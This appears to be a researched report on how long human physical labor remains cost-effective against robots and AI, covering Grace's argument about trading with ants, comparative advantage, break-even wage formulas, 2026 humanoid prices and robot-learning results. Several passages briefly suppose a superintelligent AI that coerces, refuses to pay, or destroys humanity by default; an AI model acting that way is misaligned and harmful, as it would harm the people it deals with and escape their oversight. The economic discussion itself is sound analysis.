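# How long human physical labor stays worth buying as robots and AI copies multiply

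## Why people do not trade with ants, and what it means for labor to be worth buying

Physical labor is work that people do with their bodies, such as carrying, fitting, cleaning, repairing and nursing. Machines have been taking over parts of it since the Industrial Revolution. An AI system can write computer code or plan a building, but whoever runs it needs a robot or a person to lay a cable or replace a pump. If AI takes over most of the thinking in an economy before robots can take over most of the physical work, employers could still pay for human hands and senses after they have stopped paying for human office work.

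Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do essentially all the work that a person can do remotely by computer, though some authors include physical work as well. An AI system is software, so its owner can run many AI copies of it at once, limited only by the available computing capacity, or compute. Robots have to be built, which takes motors, metal and a factory. The buyer of human labor may be an ordinary company that uses AI or, in more speculative scenarios, an AI system that controls its own money. Either buyer has to work out whether a person or a machine would do the job for less money.

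### The argument about ants

When people discuss advanced AI, one person may suggest that a powerful AI might trade with humanity instead of killing everyone, and another may reply, "We don't trade with ants." The reply implies that people are so much stronger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to offer, and that if they did, people would simply take it. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is mostly wrong about ants. It treats trade as a swap of existing objects, which the stronger party can seize, but much trade creates something new from one party's needs and the other's abilities. For example, ants could clean a pipe, a service people can't get by killing the colony and taking its food.

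Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for. Grace's list includes cleaning inside pipes and on the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, carrying adhesive to a crack, looking for smoke inside a wall, and leaving a house so that its owner doesn't have to poison them. She guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for $5 a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so the colony would eat about 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. They would probably want more than that to give up foraging, because foraging ants usually collect extra food for others in the colony.

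To estimate the work ants might do in return, she starts from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. She supposes the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than a shredded bread roll, or about 50 grams, so the colony could clear the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 buys about nine minutes. If the floor takes longer than that to sweep, the ants are cheaper. These figures are guesses or come from websites, and ants may not clear crumbs at the rate they strip a carcass. Still, even at double the price, the colony would be cheaper than a person who needed half an hour.

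People still don't hire ants, and Grace's explanation is that we can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what to do or that it will be paid. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and lasting identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so they don't face the main obstacle to trade with ants. Grace thinks this would hold even with a large gap in intelligence, because a useful bargain needs few shared concepts. For example, people and ants would both benefit if people could offer to spare a colony that moved elsewhere.

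Several readers who commented on the essay thought it attributed too much to poor communication. Even a colony that understood the offer would have to judge when the floor was clean enough, and where to put the debris if someone had moved the bin. Ants lack the flexible thinking this requires, and a similar gap could open between people and far more capable AI. That gap would matter less for physical work, where the AI can do the planning and give people one step at a time. Readers also raised the problem of trust, since hiring any worker is a risk if one in a hundred might sabotage the equipment. These objections all involve coordination costs, which Grace's $5 leaves out. Beyond the wage, a buyer spends money on instructing, checking, insuring and making room for a worker, and these costs can decide whether a cheap worker is worth hiring.

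Grace concedes that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI systems will probably at some point do everything people do. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. But she argues that AI could become much more powerful than people before it reaches that point, so people might keep a range of niche uses for a while. She does not estimate how long. One commenter answered that a short period of trade before complete uselessness is not much comfort. That is fair, so it matters how long the period would last.

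The most damaging reply to Grace's explanation is that dogs understand instruction and reward, yet people still do not bargain with them. A film dog may bring in millions, but the trainer keeps the money and the dog gets a biscuit. When people wanted animals more obliging than wolves, they bred them. Another reader objected that he would gladly give his dog treats to stop eating things that lead to vet bills if he could explain the deal, so better communication would produce at least some trade. Even so, the dogs show that communication is not enough, because a stronger party that can reshape the weaker one, or find a more convenient substitute, has little reason to share the gains.

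The comparison with dogs suggests that the stronger party sets the terms, but the weaker party's work can still be worth its cost. A shepherd feeds and houses a sheepdog because the herding is worth more than the dog's upkeep, and the shepherd takes the difference. The comparison is also loose. Unlike dogs, many people can own property, sue, or take their services to a rival. Breeding dogs from wolves took thousands of years, so a similar process would be far too slow to matter in the first decades of advanced AI, though persuasion or other manipulation might work faster. A buyer strong enough to coerce may not pay at all, although Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, finds in a simple model that the worst outcome requires an AI that people cannot punish or escape and that has no stake in their future output.

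Another commenter listed four conditions for trade with ants. People would have to be able to communicate easily with the colony, the colony would have to keep its bargains and do some useful class of tasks reliably, and people would have to be unable to build anything that did the same tasks with fewer resources. The commenter argued that the last condition fails between AI and humanity, because some technology can use fewer resources to do anything a person does. The commenter may well be right about the limits of engineering, but gave no date for when this would happen. Better machines can be possible in principle long before there are enough of them in kitchens, trenches and electrical substations, and people can sell their labor in the meantime.

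### Comparative advantage and the level of the wage

Another argument, based on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, is that people could find work even alongside machines that do everything better. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other output to make it than its trading partner does, even if it is worse at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is a critic of the argument who thinks people rely on Ricardo too heavily and expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity by default.

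| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Buns given up per hotdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 2.25 |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.5 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but time spent on hotdogs can't be spent on buns. A hotdog takes 0.6 hours in Freedonia, enough time to bake 2.25 buns. In Sylvania it takes a full hour, enough time to bake 1.5 buns. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hotdog, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and works alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, both end up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

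If Freedonia stands for AI systems with robots and Sylvania for people, the example seems to imply that people will always have work. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialize, trade with it and become more productive as the AI workforce grows.

The theorem does not fix the pay. Freedonia will give at most 2.25 buns for a hotdog, because above that price it does better to make its own. Sylvania will accept no less than 1.5, because it can bake that many in the time. An hour of Sylvanian work therefore earns between 1.5 and 2.25 buns. If a Sylvanian needs the equivalent of 3 buns per hour worked to stay alive, any trade in that range leaves both sides better off than no trade, but the Sylvanian still starves. A commenter under the forum essay relayed the same objection,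 that comparative advantage guarantees work but does not guarantee that the work pays enough to eat.

Yudkowsky's own objection is that the arithmetic assumes the workers stay alive. Once there were cars, it was not always profitable to buy a horse the hay it needed. The lower limit of 1.5 buns also holds only while the Sylvanians keep the land, fuel and ovens they need to bake for themselves, and a richer neighbor could outbid them for all three.

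Economic models of advanced AI define the upper limit more exactly. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses AGI in the wider sense, in which compute can do all economically valuable work, including physical work. As compute expands in his model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce the human work, meaning what that compute could earn in its next best use. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this result to the ants. An AGI would have other uses for its capacity, which is a reason to leave some work to weaker parties. Whether a person could live on such work depends on how much compute it takes to replace them and how valuable that compute is elsewhere. Restrepo also finds that labor's share of total income goes to zero. That alone would not make anyone poorer,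 since the share shrinks whenever output grows and pay stays the same.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that people can stay cost-effective against more capable AI if their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of compute, and if those wages still cover their outside option, the best they could get elsewhere. A wage low enough to meet the first condition may fail the second. In one simulation, the AI's skill at individual tasks stays fixed while its skill at coordinating them rises from 0.80 to 1.04 on the model's scale. At about 0.85, production by AI alone becomes cheaper than production by people alone, even when people are paid only their outside option. The people in the model are as capable as before, but the wage that would keep them competitive is now less than they could get elsewhere. The scale is specific to the model, so 0.85 doesn't correspond to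 a particular year.

### Three meanings of "how long"

The question of how long labor stays worth buying can refer to three different end points, and people who disagree about the answer sometimes mean different ones.

One is the point at which production can continue without people. Mines, power stations, chip factories and robot plants could then keep running, and repair and replace their own equipment, even if every human worker stayed home. Until then, anyone who wants to keep AI systems running needs some human labor at almost any price, which gives workers bargaining power. Human labor does not become worthless after that point. Cafeterias already run without ants, but Grace's colony would still be a bargain.

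Another is the point at which wages no longer cover upkeep, the resources needed to keep a person alive and able to work. This happens when upkeep exceeds the break-even wage, the highest wage at which hiring a person costs no more than getting the same work from a machine. The same comparison works for ants. Suppose that paying a person to sweep the cafeteria for half an hour each day costs $17.50, and that instructing the colony, checking the floor and keeping the ants off the food costs $4 a day. The colony is then worth hiring at any wage up to $13.50 a day, far above the $3 that its food costs. But if a robot can do the job for $6 a day, the buyer will pay the colony at most $2. The ants can no longer live on the work, even though the robot costs twice as much as their food.

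The commenter who raised the dogs offered chimpanzees as an example of labor worth less than its upkeep. He argued that no service a chimpanzee could sell is worth the $20,000 or more a year he assumed for its upkeep, and that the danger of being near one makes the trade even worse. People might still work for less than their upkeep if they have savings, a pension or shares in a robot company. But they would be relying on that other money to live, and anyone without it could not cover their upkeep.

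The last is the point at which no positive wage is worth paying. In the cafeteria, it comes when the robot's price falls to $4 a day. Instructing and checking the ants then costs as much as having the robot do the whole job, so at any lower price the buyer would turn the ants away even if they worked for nothing. Comparative advantage seems to rule this out only because the hotdog arithmetic omits the cost of dealing with the other party. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a related problem for work done in successive steps. Even if a person is cheaper for one step considered alone, the whole process may be cheapest with AI doing that step, because of the costs of the steps on either side. The paper deals with AI automation in general, but a warehouse could have the same problem. A person who is cheaper at one movement may also need a walkway and a safety fence, and may slow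 every machine further down the line.

As the break-even wage for a job falls, it drops below the cost of a worker's upkeep before it reaches zero, so the job stops paying a living wage before employers stop hiring people to do it. Production could become possible without people before or after either of these points. It happens early if robots can do everything but stay expensive, in which case people still earn a living because they are cheaper. It happens late if a few tasks remain hard to automate while millions of people compete to do them. The economy could then still depend on human labor while paying workers less than it costs to keep them alive.

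## What an hour of human work costs a buyer compared with an hour of robot work

A buyer can work out the break-even wage for a job from the cost of the robot that would otherwise do it. To get that cost, the buyer spreads the purchase price over the hours the robot will work before it wears out, then adds maintenance, energy and the compute that controls it. A slow robot needs more hours to do what a person does in one, so the buyer divides the total by the robot's output relative to a person's:

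Robot cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase price ÷ lifetime working hours + maintenance + energy + compute for control) ÷ output relative to a person

Subtracting the coordination cost of a human worker gives the break-even wage:

Break-even wage = robot cost per human-equivalent hour − coordination cost

Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts 10,000 working hours, so the hardware costs $2 an hour. If maintenance costs another $1 an hour and energy and compute together cost $1, an hour of the robot's time costs $4. If the robot does half as much work per hour as a person, robot work equal to one human hour costs $8. A buyer who spends $3 an hour coordinating a human worker would then pay a wage of up to $5.

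The wage here means everything the employer pays for an hour of work. If a worker earns $25 an hour, the employer owes another 20% in payroll taxes, and one week in ten is paid leave, each hour worked costs about $33. The robot's output includes only work the buyer can use, so broken plates and boxes on the wrong shelf reduce it. Its running costs include whatever the buyer pays to have it set up, watched or insured.

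### When free labor costs too much

A person can be too expensive to hire even if they work for free. In the example above, this happens if coordination costs $10 an hour instead of $3, because the break-even wage is then minus $2.

Coordination could cost that much in an automated mine. Suppose the mine has 20 driverless trucks, each earning $100 an hour, and all of them have to stop for three minutes while a person walks onto the road to clear a rock. The stoppage costs $100, whatever the person earns. A slow robot would be cheaper if the trucks could track it exactly and keep moving around it.

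In a warehouse, much of the coordination cost comes from the building. Robots can work in the dark and the cold, in aisles barely wider than they are, but people need lighting, heating, walkways, safety fences and emergency exits. Suppose these cost $200,000 a year. If 100 people each work 2,000 hours a year, that is $1 per hour of work. If only one of them stays, it is $100. The last few workers might therefore lose their jobs together, even if the robots that replace them are not very good.

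In places that have to admit people anyway, accommodating a robot costs more than accommodating a human worker. A hospital already keeps its lights on for patients, so a human nurse adds nothing to the lighting bill, while a robot needs extra space. Unitree, a Chinese company that makes some of the cheapest humanoids (robots with roughly human shape, arms and hands), tells users to keep people a safe distance from its G1 model. A care home can't do that with a fence, as a factory can.

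### How quickly a robot pays for itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers a world in which AI can already do the cognitive work that people do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor at $30 an hour. The robot covers its price after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

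Few jobs need 168 hours of work a week, though, which is more than four full-time positions. A canteen that needs a cleaner for 40 hours a week would take 25 weeks to recover the $30,000, even if the robot cleaned as well as a person. Binder's example also leaves out running costs. The table varies his figures and adds running costs of $1 or $10 per hour the robot works.

| Output relative to a person | Hours worked per day | Wage replaced | Payback, no running costs | Payback at $1 an hour | Payback at $10 an hour |
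|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24 | $30 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Half | 12 | $30 | 24 weeks | 26 weeks | 71 weeks |
| Half | 12 | $3 | 238 weeks | 714 weeks | Never |

A robot with half a person's output that works 12 hours a day takes four times as long to pay for itself as one that matches a person's output and works around the clock. If the wage is also $3 an hour instead of $30, payback takes about 240 weeks, or more than four and a half years, and the robot may wear out first. Running costs of $1 an hour barely matter when the robot replaces a $30 worker. But at a $3 wage and half a person's output, each robot hour saves only $1.50 of labor. Running costs leave 50 cents of that to pay off the purchase price, so payback takes nearly 14 years. In every case, the buyer would recover the money sooner if replacing the worker also saved coordination costs.

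Binder's $30 is a round number, close to the $35 an hour that Grace gave for light cleaning in the United States. The $3 in the table stands for a job in a much poorer country. Apart from tax, shipping and tariffs, a robot costs about the same wherever it works, while pay for the same job differs greatly between countries. A robot that saves money in a high-wage country can therefore lose money in a low-wage one, so people in low-wage countries would stay competitive for longer at a given task.

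### Robot prices in late 2026

The G1 is the usual example of a cheap humanoid robot. Unitree listed it at $16,000 in September 2025 and had cut the price to $13,500, before tax and shipping, by August 2026. According to the Russian report *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026), the starting price was still $13,500 in October, and Unitree's founder claims the company has built between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s since May 2024.

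The basic G1 could not replace many workers. It weighs about 35 kilograms, is as tall as a child and runs for about two hours on a battery. RTVI's *Цены на гуманоидных роботов в России обвалились на 42% за год* reports that each arm can carry only about 2 kilograms and that the robot has no movable hands, which Unitree offers only as an option on a more expensive version. Top3DShop's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics*, a reseller's price list, has the basic model at $21,500 and the cheapest version with hands at $64,292, which is the more relevant price for manual work.

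Cheaper humanoids have the same limitation. In June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its smaller R1 from 39,900 yuan (about $5,800) to 29,900 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The simplest version, the R1 Air, has an export price of $4,900. But its hands are rigid fists that cannot pick anything up, and its battery lasts about an hour, according to Qubit's *Megérkezett Magyarországra az olcsó humanoid robot, amit tökéletes képpel hirdetnek* (2026).

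The American company 1X charges $20,000 for NEO, a household humanoid with working hands, or $499 a month by subscription. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (2026) gave roughly the same prices a year after orders opened. The subscription would come to 68 cents an hour if a subscriber could keep NEO busy every hour of the month, or nearly $2.90 an hour at 40 hours a week.

Average prices have fallen faster than the list price of any one model. The average price of Unitree's humanoids was 593,400 yuan in 2023, 260,400 in 2024 and 166,400 (about $24,000) in 2025, according to its share prospectus, as reported in 中国基金报's *宇树科技R1人形机器人降价* (2026). Part of the drop may be because customers bought smaller models. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with the 15–20% the bank had forecast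 earlier.

Falling prices give some buyers a reason to wait. If prices drop by 40% a year, a $20,000 robot will cost $12,000 next year. Hiring a person at $3 an hour for a 2,000-hour year costs $6,000, so hiring now and buying the robot next year costs $18,000, or $2,000 less than buying today. At $30 an hour, the year's labor would cost $60,000, and waiting would cost far more than buying today. Early buyers may also recover little by reselling. An unsigned trade article, RFID世界网's *宇树机器人降价25%* (2026), claims that research humanoids that once cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan now resell for 30,000 to 60,000, though it gives no sales records.

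### Wear, electricity and control

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates the other terms in the formula. He assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours, so a $10,000 machine costs about 40 cents an hour. He also assumes that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, which roughly doubles the hourly cost. He thinks cars could easily need 10% a year, and he chose a higher rate for robots because they are more complex.

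Those figures for service life and maintenance are assumptions. Unitree's warranty, a poor substitute for measured service life, covers the basic G1 for eight months and the more expensive version for 18. If a $13,500 G1 worked around the clock and failed on the day its warranty ended, the hardware would have cost $2.31 an hour. If it lasted the three years Todd assumes, the hardware would cost 51 cents an hour.

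Better data would have to come from robots doing paid work for long periods. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that most customers for humanoids want them for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (2026), are more optimistic and think Unitree's G1 is entering viable deployments in 2026. Even so, a robot that started work in 2026 can't yet have shown that it lasts three years.

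A robot also can't work around the clock on one battery. Inc. Russia describes an upgraded G1 with a 9-amp-hour battery and a 5-amp charger. A full charge takes nearly two hours, about as long as the robot can then run, so it will stand idle for almost half the day unless the owner buys a spare battery or powers it through its external power port.

Electricity for NEO costs about 2 cents an hour. The robot runs for up to four hours on a 0.75-kilowatt-hour battery, according to Notebookcheck, so it draws about 190 watts, and Todd uses a US electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

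The cost of controlling a robot is harder to estimate. Todd starts from the roughly 300 tokens, or pieces of words, that a person can take in or produce each minute. Video and cross-checking might require ten times as many, or 180,000 tokens an hour. That would have cost about $10 at OpenAI's prices for o1, its most expensive model when he wrote. He expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, so the same control would cost about $1.11 an hour after two years and almost nothing after six. His estimate assumes that 180,000 tokens an hour are enough to control a robot.

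The cost of AI on computer tasks gives some support for a low figure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculates that the most advanced models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks long enough that the models succeed half the time. Three percent of $30 is 90 cents. But computer tasks don't require split-second control of a moving arm, and a robot that fails half the time may break things.

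The buyer also pays whatever the supplier charges to control the robot, which may be well above the cost of the compute. Under30CEO's *Tesla Cybercab Monthly Fee Shows the Hardware Pricing Trap* (2026) reports that customers who ordered Tesla's driverless Cybercab in November faced a price of $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month to operate it. After complaints, Elon Musk suggested the fee should be closer to $115. A robot maker with few competitors could charge a similar fee, based on the wages its customers save.

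If the robot can't do a task alone, the control term includes a human wage. 1X employees in the United States guide NEO through unfamiliar chores by teleoperation, or remote control. In an early press test, NEO took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing while a person controlled every movement. Suppose someone folding by hand takes 30 seconds and the operator costs $30 an hour. Control alone then costs $120 per human-equivalent hour, so it would be cheaper for the household to hire the operator to fold the laundry in person.

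The next table combines these figures into two cases. Both assume the robot can do the job without an operator and use Todd's maintenance rate. The favorable case uses NEO's price, a three-year life and control costs of $1.11 an hour. The other uses the reseller's price for a G1 with hands, an 18-month life (the length of its warranty) and control costs of $10 an hour.

| | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
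|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $20,000 | $64,292 |
| Working life | 3 years, 24 hours a day | 18 months, 12 hours a day |
| Hardware per hour | $0.76 | $9.79 |
| Maintenance per hour | $0.75 | $4.84 |
| Energy per hour | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Control per hour | $1.11 | $10.00 |
| Output relative to a person | Equal | Half |
| Cost per human-equivalent hour | $2.64 | $49.30 |

With a coordination cost of $3 an hour, the break-even wage is about $46 in the unfavorable case and already below zero in the favorable one. Whether a robot undercuts a person therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts, how much it gets done and what its control costs, as well as on its list price. If a robot can't do the job at all, no purchase price is low enough.

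Todd expects the cost to keep falling. He starts from a price of about $100,000, well above what the small Unitree models cost, and assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar power. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times today's output, a robot would cost around $10,000. He thinks $2,000 is possible eventually, because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the material in a car. An hour of robot work would then cost less than $1, and perhaps less than 20 cents.

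The forecast depends heavily on the 20% drop per doubling. Todd says estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 5%, ten doublings would only lower the price to about $60,000, while at 40% it would fall to about $600. Binder is more cautious and expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars even if factories make as many of them as cars.

If Todd's lowest figure proves right, coordination costs would matter more than wages. Suppose a supervisor who earns $30 an hour spends half a minute of each hour checking on a worker. That half minute costs 25 cents, more than a robot would cost for the whole hour.

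### Why a scarce robot costs more than it takes to build

These estimates base a robot's price on the cost of making it, but buyers pay the market price, which can be much higher when robots are scarce. Suppose a robot does a person's work and costs $3 an hour to build and run, while hiring a person costs $30 including coordination. If there are only enough robots for one job in ten, employers will bid the rent up to nearly $30, because any rent below that still saves them money. Employers still need people for the other nine jobs, so the shortage keeps the human wage from falling. The rent falls toward $3 only when there are enough robots for nearly all the jobs.

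This would still be true if manufacturers kept their prices low and sold robots by waiting list. Customers who got robots would keep the savings, and everyone still waiting would have to hire people. An employer who already owned a robot would also have to consider what others would pay to rent it. If a neighbor would pay $29 an hour, the employer would do better to rent out the robot and hire a person who would do the job for $10 an hour.

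Binder expects shortages of this kind at the start of a robot boom. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods for a while. Existing factories would become more profitable and produce more. He thinks they would plausibly employ more people while the boom lasted. High rents would also pay for new robot factories, so how long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly manufacturers can add capacity.

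Unitree already charges far more than its robots cost to make. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 60.13% in 2025. At that margin, a $13,500 G1 would cost about $5,400 to make. The trade article with the resale prices gives a similar figure for the parts, 41,600 yuan, or about $6,000. Scarcity is probably not the reason for the markup, because most customers aren't using humanoids to save on wages, and a company with more orders than it could fill would have had little reason to cut the R1's price.

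Governments can also make robots scarce. In 2026 the United States restricted foreign-made humanoids, and DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* reports that the rules could keep future Unitree models off the American market, though existing models are approved. If American employers can't buy the cheapest robots, the break-even wage in the United States will depend on the price of more expensive ones, and workers there can charge more before a robot becomes the cheaper choice.

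## Which physical tasks robots can do and which still need people

By October 2026 robots could fold shirts, pack phones and make espresso, mostly in tests where people prepared each attempt and handled failures. None of these tests resembled an ordinary working day for a plumber or a nurse.

A robot can fail at a task because its body is inadequate or because its software controls the body badly. The difference affects how long people stay useful, because a company can copy better software to all its robots in a day but has to design, build and ship better hands.

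### The tasks that heavy industry needs

In July 2026 Binder published a breakdown of the work in an economy that builds its own robots, chips, factories and power stations. He used US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate what such an economy would contain if chips and robots replaced its workers. He then split its occupations into activities using O*NET, a US database of what people do in each job, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. He sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

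About a third of the work, 33%, requires movement and dexterity. The table calls this manual work and divides it by where it happens.

| Type of work | Share of manual work | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | – | More than half |
| Operating vehicles and machines | – | 6% |
| Looking, reading instruments and measuring | – | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About half | About 16% |
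| Manual work in the field | 32% | About 11% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | 18% | About 6% |

The remote work is mostly routine record-keeping, paperwork and coordination. The owner of a crane or truck can replace its operator by adding sensors and letting an AI control the machine. Some mines already use driverless trucks.

Factories are the easiest place to automate manual work, because the owner controls the layout and the flow of parts. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than people. But most of them can only repeat fixed movements, and setting up those movements costs several times as much as the arm. An AGI that could watch the arm and correct its movements would remove much of that expense.

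Outdoor work is less predictable. On a building site, machines dig, grade and pour, while people do the jobs in between, such as joining buried pipes, tying steel reinforcement and bolting a beam while a crane holds it. Binder thinks machines could do these jobs too, because the parts are large and the work is coarse, but he did not assess them one by one. This omission is considerable because field work makes up nearly a third of the manual total.

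Repairs are harder still. No two breakdowns are quite alike, and a mechanic often has to reach around whatever is already in the way.

Binder's figures are a poor guide to total employment because they leave out work that an economy devoted to expanding its own industry would not need, such as waiting tables, babysitting and caring. They are more useful for judging whether production could continue without people. Because Binder weights activities by the number of workers, a task that takes ten minutes of a shift can count as much as one that fills it. He also assumes that AGI already exists to run the machines, which makes his conclusions much more favorable to robots than any test results from 2026.

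### What human senses are still needed for

Most of the 8% spent looking and measuring needs no dedicated worker if an AI can interpret the readings. The owner can fit sensors to pumps, tanks and electrical panels and send the data to one place. When readings must come from a different spot each time, a drone or a four-legged robot can carry the camera.

Whether a sensor saves money depends on how often someone needs the reading. Suppose a worker paid $30 an hour spends one minute a day checking a gauge. That minute costs 50 cents, so a sensor that costs $200 to buy and install pays for itself in 400 days. If the gauge needs checking only once a month, paying off the sensor takes about 33 years. People may keep checking little-used equipment in old buildings long after sensors could do it, especially if they are there for another reason.

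An experienced technician also interprets the readings and judges whether a noise or a stain is a sign of trouble. With AGI, that judgment would no longer require a person on site if cameras and microphones could capture the same evidence.

Touch is harder to replace, because people use it to control their movements as well as to gather information. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Others register texture, deeper vibration or the stretching of the skin, while sensors in the muscles and tendons measure force. An electrician uses all of these to attach a connector behind a panel, where their own hand blocks the view.

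### How a robot learns a task

Training usually starts with teleoperation. A person guides the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. In imitation learning, a neural network learns from these recordings to predict what the person would do next. A robot trained this way is at best about as good as its operator. Its small errors can also add up until it faces a situation that none of the recordings covered.

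Reinforcement learning improves a robot through practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The company first trains a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one task, such as assembling boxes. The robot then tries the task itself. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

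A second neural network uses these attempts to estimate how far the robot is from finishing at any moment. If an action brings the robot closer to finishing than the network predicted, the system labels it good. The main model trains on both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and when the robot is working, the system prompts the model for good ones. This lets the robot learn from failed attempts without copying them.

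The amount of practice varied by task. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Box output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. They had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or make a double espresso, and ten minutes to assemble, label and stack a box. Most failures with the boxes happened because the robots ran out of time. If a person folds a T-shirt in 30 seconds, a robot that took the full 200 seconds would fold 15% as many. At that speed, a robot costing $4 an hour to own and run would cost about $27 for the work a person does in an hour.

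### Results from 2026

Physical Intelligence's next model needs less training for each new job. The single model in *π0.7* (2026) roughly matched separate models the company had trained for espresso, laundry and boxes, and it finished more laundry and boxes per hour. Its training data included slow and failed attempts, each labeled with its speed, quality and mistakes, so an operator could ask for a fast attempt at the highest quality. If one model can do many jobs, a buyer doesn't have to pay for hundreds of demonstrations of each.

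The model could also control a robot that had never practiced the task. It folded shirts with a pair of long, heavy arms for which the company had no laundry data, and did as well as expert teleoperators on their first attempts with the same arms. But the operators were using the robot's simple two-fingered grippers, and would presumably have been much faster with their own hands. Some unfamiliar tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, also required step-by-step spoken instructions.

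*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes how up to 96 robots learned from one another's attempts. Experts first trained them with demonstrations and corrections, then the robots supplied their own examples. Whenever a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of video from just before the failure and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. The shared model then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done next.

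The resulting models succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of attempts at five tasks. Each task was tried 120 times on two robots that had not contributed training data. In phone packaging, successes rose from 95 of 120 attempts (79.2%) to 118 (98.3%). Two failures are too few to estimate the long-run failure rate precisely, and it could plausibly be close to 6%.

That improvement would save a lot of human labor. Suppose a robot packs one phone a minute, and a person takes two minutes to fix each failure. At 79.2% success, the robot fails about 12 times an hour and needs about 25 minutes of the person's time, so one person can look after two robots. At 98.3%, it fails about once an hour, and one person can look after about 30.

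Equipment faults also needed attention, occurring every 22 minutes on average across the 96 robots, or about every 35 hours per robot if all of them were running. They took up only 1.3% of total robot time, because the system restarted failed robots while the rest kept working. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded and put everything back for the next one. A customer would have to automate that work or hire someone to do it.

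Results are worse when the work is finer or the robot has had less practice. On the delicate handling tasks in *World-to-Wrist* (2026), the best model succeeded 70% of the time, another succeeded 54% of the time, and π0 succeeded 42% of the time. π0 is an older Physical Intelligence model that was also the starting point for the 96 robots. Because the tasks were different, the gap doesn't measure the effect of practice alone, but it shows that the same basic model can look reliable in one laboratory and unreliable in another.

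A success rate is also a poor guide to how long a robot can work alone. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes two measures closer to what a buyer needs: tasks completed per hour and average operating time between interventions. Amin and colleagues' robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These were single long runs, so they don't give a reliable average.

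A robot can succeed more often and still become less useful if recovering from its remaining failures takes more time or help, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Suppose an update cuts failures from four an hour to two, but each failure now jams the gripper and takes ten minutes to fix instead of two. The robot then needs 20 minutes of help an hour, up from eight.

### Robots in paid work

The Physical Intelligence boxes are the closest of these examples to paid work, because a factory used them for real packaging. The company hasn't said what the factory paid or whether the robot cost less than a person.

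Robots with narrower jobs have much longer commercial records. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, and Waymo's driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of kilometers in more than ten American cities. But Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software before it can start there, while a human driver who moves can start work almost immediately.

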